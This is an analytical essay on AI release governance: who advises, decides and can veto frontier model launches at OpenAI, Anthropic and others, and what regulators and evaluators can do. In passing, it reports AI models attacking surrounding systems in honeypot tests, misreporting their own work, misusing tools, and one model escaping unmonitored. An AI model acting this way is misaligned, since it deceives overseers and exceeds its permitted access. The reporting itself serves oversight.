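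Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, "appropriate" governance bodies review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, an early warning that the model is approaching a dangerous capability. The framework lists two Google DeepMind councils "and/or" a Google compliance council as examples, without specifying which of them must approve.

Whether that conjunction means "and" or "or" could determine the outcome. Suppose one council approves the plan on Monday and another rejects it on Tuesday. The rejection stops the plan under "and", but Monday's approval is enough under "or". Someone also has to choose which councils are appropriate, and that person could send a borderline case to whichever council seems most likely to approve it. The rule would be better without that choice, even if nobody is suspected of misusing it.

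In Microsoft's framework of February 2025, "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" make the final decision after receiving test results and a recommendation. The recommendation must include a case that safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is close to OpenAI's arrangement, except that "officers" is plural. The phrase doesn't specify whether one officer can approve the model if another disagrees. Allowing delegates makes it even harder for a reviewer to tell whose approval counts.

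The table compares the rules that identify particular offices or bodies.

| Rule | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse | If they disagree | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board | Leadership can reject the advice or proceed without it | Covers significant internal agents and, during development, Critical models |
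| Anthropic, version 2 | Staff and other experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No specific power; the board and Trust receive the decision first | Apparently waits, since both must agree | Covers some risks from internal use |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare the response plan | One or more councils | No specific power | Depends on how one reads "and/or" | Extended in September 2025 to some large-scale internal use |
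| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | No specific power; general board oversight | Officers can reject the advice; no rule for a split between officers | The decision clause does not single it out |

Other companies' 2025 frameworks use looser descriptions. Meta refers to senior-level decision-makers, which is as vague as Amazon's "senior leadership".

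xAI proposed to designate risk owners for areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. But being responsible for reducing a risk is different from having authority over a release. If the owner for cyberattacks is satisfied and the owner for biological weapons isn't, someone still has to decide whether the model goes out.

### What a scoring study found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study that described Amazon's go/no-go decision, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. The companies scored between 8% and 35% overall. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored about 52%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices.

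The study found that frameworks often don't make clear who makes the final decision and who can veto it. The wording from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta supports this finding. OpenAI is clear about who makes the final decision but gives its advisers no veto.

The scores measure what companies have published. A company might score too low because it keeps a precise procedure private, or score well for a procedure it ignores. The overall percentages also combine decision-making with many other subjects, so a company with a higher total is not necessarily clearer about who decides. The finding about unclear authority is more informative here than the totals, because outsiders can check it by reading the relevant clauses.

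### Who decided to release GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much judgement the final decision involves. Before launching the model, OpenAI reported that it refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also ran "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to cheat by attacking the systems around it. Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

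Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests. OpenAI had other protections, including monitoring that could stop suspicious activity, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Someone had to judge whether the combined safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI's announcement said "we believe" the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release. Under Appendix B, the SAG assesses whether safeguards meet that standard, and the chief executive or his designee decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The announcement did not separate these two judgements, so readers can't tell what the SAG recommended or who accepted the risk.

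OpenAI seems to have applied a firmer rule to internal use. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI described "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". If the process works as described, employees can't use a model until it passes the evaluation. Whoever sets the passing mark, or can waive it, has much of the real authority.

A deployment rule also has little effect when people don't think they are deploying anything. In Constantin's account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The important decision was whether to monitor a test, and nobody would naturally have sent that to the chief executive as a release decision.

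### Who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, according to the Greek outlet reporter.gr. She said the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so might have been unsafe.

The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. A day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products, OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back. It therefore gave up something of commercial value, which suggests that the safety findings had a real influence on the decision.

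It is less clear who weighed them. The Greek report, like the other news accounts, attributed the decision to "the company" without naming a person or body. OpenAI used "we" in its November account. Jain's role in explaining the decision doesn't show that she made it. Under Appendix B, the head of safety systems has go/no-go power only if the chief executive has designated her.

If OpenAI followed Appendix B, the decision belonged to Altman or his designee. That is the best guess from the rules, but several sequences of events would fit what the company disclosed. Jain's team might have withdrawn the model before the SAG reviewed it. The SAG might have advised against the release, and Altman might have agreed. Or Altman might have stopped the launch even though his advisers were willing to accept the risk.

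If Jain's team could withdraw the model on its own, safety staff have more authority in practice than Appendix B gives them. If Altman followed the SAG's advice, the case shows only that advice can work when the executive accepts it. Neither possibility would show what happens at OpenAI when the SAG wants to stop a model that the chief executive wants to release.

It is also uncertain whether OpenAI used the Preparedness Framework's process. Jain's reasons would fit it, because OpenAI lists evidence that a model consistently follows instructions as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model, and gives lying to the user as an example of evidence against this. But the quoted remarks refer to a "bar" for safety and alignment, without mentioning a capability threshold or a recommendation from the SAG. OpenAI may have treated the matter as an ordinary decision about product quality, which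 could involve different people.

According to Rai, Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for releasing models to users. This does not rule out a lower bar for employees, and none of the accounts identifies who would have decided whether staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra.

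## Boards and trusts with power over a release

Under OpenAI's rules, Sam Altman can approve a release against his advisers' recommendation, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, can stop it. The SSC began in 2024 as a group of advisers that included Altman. Among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, only OpenAI appears to have published a rule that specifically lets directors halt a release.

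### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024 that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Its leaders were the directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Five employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and safety systems. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and send recommendations to the full board.

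These members were useful for a review because they knew the company's processes well. But several were assessing their own work, and Altman was advising a board that was supposed to supervise him. When Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board that summer, OpenAI still described the committee's job as making recommendations.

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI made the committee an independent board committee and gave it the power to delay a release until company leaders had addressed its concerns (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The leaders would also brief it on safety evaluations before major releases. Kolter chaired the committee, and the other members were the directors D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman was no longer a member (Engadget, *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and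 no Sam Altman*).

OpenAI gave this authority to the committee "along with the full board". In the announcement, it did not specify whose decision would stand if the four committee members wanted to delay a launch and the other directors didn't.

OpenAI also promised a new framework with defined success criteria for launches, which the SSC would approve. Seven months later it published the current Preparedness Framework, whose Appendix B gives leadership the final say on amendments. The two frameworks may not be the same, but if they are, the committee has less control over the rules than OpenAI first described.

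### What California and Delaware secured

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, because both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

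After the two offices pressed it, OpenAI changed the plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the Foundation received about 26% of the company. It controls the company through a special class of shares rather than the size of its stake. These shares let the Foundation's board appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

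On 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding that sets out the SSC's authority. The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation's board and can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a model's release, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit release.

The last part extends the SSC's power beyond the risks in the Preparedness Framework. For example, the SSC could stop a model whose only danger was its ability to manipulate voters, a risk the framework leaves out.

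The memorandum also mostly closes the gap from 2024, because it gives the SSC the authority to halt a release without mentioning the full board. It is less clear about internal use. The SSC oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, so it can presumably require safeguards before employees get a model. But the memorandum only mentions halting a "release", and OpenAI could argue that giving staff access isn't one.

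OpenAI can't withdraw from the memorandum without California's written consent, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the SSC's authority, but it does not need his permission. The SSC's power is therefore more secure than it would be under a company policy, though the Foundation's board could still weaken it.

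### Approval beforehand or a power to halt

Some language in the California memorandum suggests that the SSC must approve a release in advance, and some suggests that it can only veto one. If prior approval is required, a model would have to wait when the committee fails to meet.

The memorandum commits the company and the Foundation to a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Approval normally comes before an action, so the company seems to have to ask for it first. The memorandum separately gives the SSC authority to require safeguards or halt a release, which the SSC would hardly need if every release already required its approval.

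The two may be consistent if the SSC approves the company's safety processes and steps in on particular models when it is worried. The approval right covers safety and security actions "as described above", and the text above it concerns "processes and practices". On this reading, the SSC might approve a rule for testing models without having to approve each model that passes.

But the memorandum also calls the approval right "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". There is some evidence that this practice included reviewing individual models. OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the committee on major releases, and Kolter later testified about the committee's "final review" of models. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as GPT-6 Astra. A final say could mean only a veto,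 so this doesn't settle whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee says nothing.

The contract would probably show whether OpenAI needs the SSC's approval for each release. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of the restructuring. The board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which defines the SSC's authority, is also unpublished. The public documents clearly show that the SSC can halt a release, but outsiders can't confirm whether it must also approve each one.

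### What directors may consider

In an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors balance the stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But on safety and security, the California memorandum allows OpenAI's company directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same limit applies to SSC members acting for the committee.

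Suppose the SSC is deciding whether to delay a model for a month, which would cost the company $2 billion in sales. The rule bars members from opposing the delay to protect those sales. But a member could still oppose it on mission grounds, by arguing that the company needs the money for safety research or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The rule removes the crudest conflict of interest, but it can't stop directors from finding a mission-related reason to make the profitable choice.

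The mission-only rule also has a more practical gap, because the memorandum applies it to the company's board and the SSC without mentioning executives. The rule binds Altman when he votes as a director, but it is less clear that it binds him when he makes the first decision on a release as chief executive, which is when most releases are decided. If the SSC never takes up a model, possibly no one bound by the rule has considered it.

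### Two formal delays

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

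The two formal delays are at least some evidence that the nonprofit has restrained the company, which critics had doubted. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it imposed its values on the business.

The delays are hard to interpret because, in the quoted testimony, Kolter does not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what the SSC wanted changed. A two-day delay to finish a report would be very different from a two-month delay to fix a dangerous flaw. Kolter also described requests, while the memorandum gives the SSC authority to "require" things. The company may have treated the requests as orders because it knew the committee could issue one, or it may have agreed because the delays were only a minor inconvenience.

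Executives may not have pushed back because they accept the SSC's authority, or because the SSC has not yet asked for anything they strongly opposed. If they refused a request and the company then obeyed an order from the SSC, that would be more worrying, but it would also be better evidence of the SSC's power.

The informal delays may be the more important part of the testimony. Unlike the Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can bypass, the SSC can apparently slow a release just by asking for more data. That works only if the company waits for the answer, so the SSC must review at least some releases before launch. A count of formal delays misses these requests, so it understates the committee's influence.

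Kolter's testimony came too early to cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, so it would have been an obvious model for the SSC to review. Sizov's account describes the committee's authority over such models but not how the committee used it. There appears to be no public record of whether the SSC approved Astra, asked for changes or didn't object, or of what part, if any, it played in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month.

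### Part-time directors with two jobs

Not For Private Gain accepted that the restructuring improved on OpenAI's original plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) singled out the rule that directors must put the mission ahead of stockholders in safety decisions. The group's later criticism is mainly that the SSC lacks the people and independence to use its authority well.

The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the known hires work on grants and general operations. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer made a similar point to the jury.

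Having its own staff would help the SSC in a case like Astra's, where the model still failed to refuse some harmful requests in jailbreak tests. A director would want to know whether real attackers would do better than the testers, and whether the monitoring would catch the requests that got through. Kolter has the technical background to ask these questions, but checking the answers could take several people days of work. Without its own staff, the SSC would have to rely on the company's staff to do it.

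The memorandum partly remedies this. The company must provide the personnel and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. The board could therefore demand ten engineers for the SSC, which makes the apparent lack of staff harder to excuse. But engineers on loan from the company might hesitate to criticize a launch that their colleagues had spent a year preparing.

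The critics' other main complaint is that the two boards have almost the same members. In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that buy OpenAI's products.

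The overlap extends to the SSC, where all of the four members OpenAI named in September 2024 except Kolter are also company directors. Those three must help the business succeed as directors, but must ignore the company's financial interests when they review a model's safety.

The one advantage of overlap is that directors who sit on both boards already know the company's plans and can support the SSC at the company if it orders a halt. A completely separate nonprofit board might have to fight the company's board to enforce the same order. But overlap helps only when the directors agree with the SSC. If they don't, the Foundation's last resort is to remove the company's directors, and most of the Foundation's board would be voting to remove themselves.

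OpenAI has given few direct replies. In 2025 it did not answer a question from the news organization CalMatters about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty. In September 2026 it did not respond when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after that summer's breach of Hugging Face, according to Sizov.

At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it didn't, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the nonprofit as an overseer. An answer about research staff is weak evidence for that, especially since the SSC had already delayed models. But it does suggest that the nonprofit expected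 to depend on the company's safety experts.

### Paul Christiano and the October deadline

On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He advised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation announced that, in his role as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal seems to limit his work for the government rather than for the SSC.

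Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that the official was joining the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. However, the Foundation announced him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can attend its meetings but isn't a director of the company.

By late October 2026, OpenAI needed a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's condition required two such directors, including the SSC's chair, and Kolter and Christiano make two. California's condition required that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, serve only on that board. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano would not qualify. That would be a strange reason to reject him, since a new outsider is arguably more independent than an existing director who gives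 up one of two seats.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, accepted that his appointment met the requirement. It criticized the appointment for coming only about six weeks before the deadline and for doing only the minimum, which left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards.

Christiano could have more influence on the SSC than one seat would normally give him, because he is an expert in the problem that worries the committee most. He is also hard to dismiss as a company loyalist. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

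Christiano may still be outvoted. If the SSC's other four members are the same as in 2024, three of its five members also sit on the company's board. His arrival didn't oblige OpenAI to publish the approval contract or give the SSC its own staff. He wants the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard the SSC hasn't shown much yet, since outsiders can't tell which models it delayed or why.

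### Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation in which a body outside management holds special shares. When Anthropic described this body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company. They would elect and remove some of its directors, and over time a majority. Large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

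The trustees' power to choose directors could shape how Anthropic treats safety for years. Directors who owe their seats to the trustees may question a risky plan more closely than directors chosen by investors, and the chief executive may drop a plan because he expects the board to dislike it. But this power does not let the trustees stop a release themselves. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would need directors who agreed with them, those directors would need to win a board vote, and the board would need to instruct the chief executive to stop.

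The trustees can't simply tell the directors they elect how to vote, because Delaware law requires directors to use their own judgement. A director might read the same safety report as the trustees and decide that the model was fine. The trustees could replace her, but her replacement would also have to use his own judgement.

Version 2 of Anthropic's safety policy required executives to inform the Trust before deploying a model. The trustees could therefore object before deployment, but the policy didn't give them the right to block it.

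Anthropic's board, like any company's, can order the chief executive to delay a model release even without a rule about releases, and it can dismiss him if he refuses. Its directors may consider commercial interests along with the public benefit, while OpenAI's must ignore commercial interests in safety decisions.

If the OpenAI Foundation could only choose directors, it would be in much the same position as the Trust. But the Foundation can also intervene in a particular launch through the SSC.

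### One week before a disputed launch

Suppose a company's safety reviewers object on Monday to a model release planned for Friday, and the chief executive decides to go ahead anyway. The bodies that might intervene have very different options.

| Body | What it can do by Friday | Can it stop the launch itself? | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Ask for data, require safeguards or order a halt | Yes | Depends on whether the launch needs its approval |
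| OpenAI Foundation's board | Replace the company's directors and possibly reverse the decision | Possibly | The launch proceeds |
| OpenAI's company board | Order the chief executive to wait | Yes | The launch proceeds |
| Anthropic's board | Order the chief executive to wait | Yes | The launch proceeds under version 2 |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Object, or replace directors it elected | No | The launch proceeds |

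The Foundation's position is uncertain. Appendix B lets "the board" reverse leadership's decision, but OpenAI wrote it before the restructuring and has not updated it to say which of the two boards now has that power.

The SSC can act on a dispute only if it knows about it. Its chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as the company's directors, but this doesn't entitle him to hear about the reviewers' objections if the directors aren't told. The SSC can also demand information, but it has to know what to ask for. A rule requiring the company to send the SSC every rejected safety recommendation within a day would solve this with little effort.

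If Kolter hears about the objection on Tuesday, he can ask for the test results, and the company might postpone the launch while it prepares them. If it doesn't postpone, the SSC can order a halt. The public documents don't specify how much notice a meeting needs, how many members must attend or whether Kolter could order a temporary halt alone.

Suppose the SSC orders a halt on Thursday and the chief executive refuses to obey. The company's board could overrule him that evening. If it sided with him, the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors, or California's attorney general could take the dispute to court. Either step might take longer than a day, and the model could already be in use by then. Still, releasing the model against the SSC's order would break a commitment to the state, which gives him a strong reason to wait.

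At Anthropic, the trustees' quickest way to delay a launch is to call the directors and ask them to meet. If a majority supports a delay, the board can postpone the launch in an afternoon. If not, the trustees can start replacing the directors they elected, but the new directors would have to read the reports, meet and win a vote before the launch date.

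## What governments and outside evaluators can decide

If a company's executives and directors all want to release a model, few outsiders can stop them. Evaluators can test the model, advise its developer and often publish what they find. Some officials can demand documents or seek fines. The European Commission can restrict a model within the European Union. In June 2026, an export-control order from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

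| Body | What it can do | Can it stop or withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models that developers hand over, advise and publish | No |
| US federal test centre | Test models that developers hand over, advise and publish | No |
| METR at Anthropic, Apollo at OpenAI | Examine models and internal work by agreement, and publish with some redactions | No |
| California and New York | Require disclosures and incident reports, and seek penalties | Not under their AI safety laws |
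| European Commission | Demand documents, test models and impose fines | Yes, within the EU |
| US Commerce Department | Require licences for exports | It did in June 2026, on disputed legal grounds |

### Government test centres

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers for access to their models. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the institute helped look for ways around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By September, there were reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

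The institute can object when a developer declines a test, but the developer can still launch the model. A developer can therefore avoid an unwelcome finding by never asking for the test.

The American centre began with similar arrangements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after public release and to work with it on reducing risks, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements did not provide for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, so outsiders might never learn what the institute advised or whether the companies followed its advice.

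The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its safety assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. One director had lasted only days and the next a few months. Officials had also asked staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics worried that the administration might alter or mute their findings. That would be a serious loss, because the institute can't give orders and publishing is one of its few ways to put pressure on a company.

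Testing a model after its release is easier, because an investigator can sign up as a customer. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. In less than 12 hours of testing on each, they got past the safeguards and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms.

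The tests show that a government body can find weaknesses without a developer's permission. But the GAO didn't release its report until 18 November, months after the tests, and people were using the models all that time.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside experts work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators would see much more than a tester who receives a finished model shortly before launch. They could follow a model through training, talk to staff and investigate why something went wrong.

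Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Their concern seems reasonable, since a consultant who criticizes a model might risk a much larger contract.

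METR, the nonprofit evaluator, got stronger terms in October. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

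Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters reported that week that, before this arrangement, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Most evaluators will have less freedom than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

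- Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.
- The top tier, which METR occupies alone, adds access close to an employee's.

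OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators it signed in November, set stricter limits on publishing what employees say. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, thezvi reports. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

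Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager ignored a warning about a training run. If Apollo finds the warning in a log, it can report what happened. If the warning was spoken and never recorded, Apollo may be able to report only that OpenAI would not confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it harder to expose a failure that nobody wrote down.

None of the terms that Anthropic, OpenAI or the evaluators have described lets an evaluator delay or stop a model's release. If METR found a dangerous flaw, Anthropic would still decide whether to launch. The threat of a critical report might change its mind, but that threat is weaker if the report comes out months later.

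Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. METR has similar access but lacks their authority, because bank inspectors work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct and METR does not.

### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier models. Articles 91 and 92 allow it to demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model, including through access to source code. Article 93 allows it to ask a provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

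The Commission's power under Article 93 is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but it has a strong reason to comply until it wins.

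The Act lets developers release a model without the Commission's approval. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, that threshold. After that, they can sell the model unless the Commission intervenes. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments. This gives the developer a fair chance to respond, but it could easily take longer than the few days available before a disputed launch.

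The Commission therefore has real authority over a model, but it will probably use it mainly after release. Its order also would not stop the company from selling the model in California or Japan.

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice deals with how companies make their own decisions. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to determine whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and to proceed only if they are. Signatories that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta has refused.

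They also promise to assign responsibility for those risks across the organization. The code separates four roles: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work of managing them, and giving assurance that this work is adequate. A developer might assign oversight to a board committee, ownership to its head of research, support and monitoring to a chief risk officer, and assurance to its internal auditors.

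The code comes closer than the Californian or New York laws to requiring a company to specify who decides on a launch. An employee who discovers a new biological risk should be able to find out which executive manages it. But that executive, like the risk owners xAI proposed, may not be the person who decides whether to launch. The code calls for a clear division of work, which a company could provide without specifying who makes that decision.

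### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the internal governance that enforces these procedures.

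SB 53 neither names an official who approves releases nor requires the company to name an executive who does. A developer could describe its process in detail and still leave the final decision to "senior leadership". The state learns how the company says it makes decisions, which is useful but may not show who made a particular one.

SB 53 has more force than a pure disclosure rule because developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promises to complete a particular test before releasing a model and then skips it, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with billions in revenue, that is small compared with the cost of delaying a major product. The company can also reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. The law doesn't let the attorney general halt the launch, although his separate agreement with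 OpenAI protects a board committee's power to do so.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines start after something has gone wrong, so they do little to resolve a disagreement before release.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to define "unreasonable", but reviewers could still have told an executive that a launch might be illegal. The final amendments removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

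The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office may get better information than California does, but the Act gives it no power to approve or veto a release. The Act also doesn't require companies to name a decision owner.

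### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

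An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedure, for example whether the safeguards report reached the chief executive before a launch. But if the procedure lets the chief executive ignore the report, the company can pass the audit and still release the model. A board committee could stop the release if the company gives it a veto, but the company might give it only a quarterly briefing.

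Head Topics reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but it is unclear what he could do if a company dropped its auditor. OpenAI has presented its agreements with the four evaluators as meeting its commitments under the accord, but thezvi objected that it did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. The accord could therefore make it easier for a company to deliver less than it had promised elsewhere.

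| Instrument | Does it name an outside decider? | Must the company name its own? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, the Commission can restrict a model | No | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | No | It must allocate responsibility for risks, but not clearly for the launch decision | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, it must describe its governance | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No, it must describe its governance | Binding from January 2027 |
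| White House Accord | No | It commits to a board committee, which may only oversee | Voluntary |

### Voluntary federal tests under Executive Order 14409

The US government already had a voluntary testing scheme when the companies signed the accord. Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies were to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

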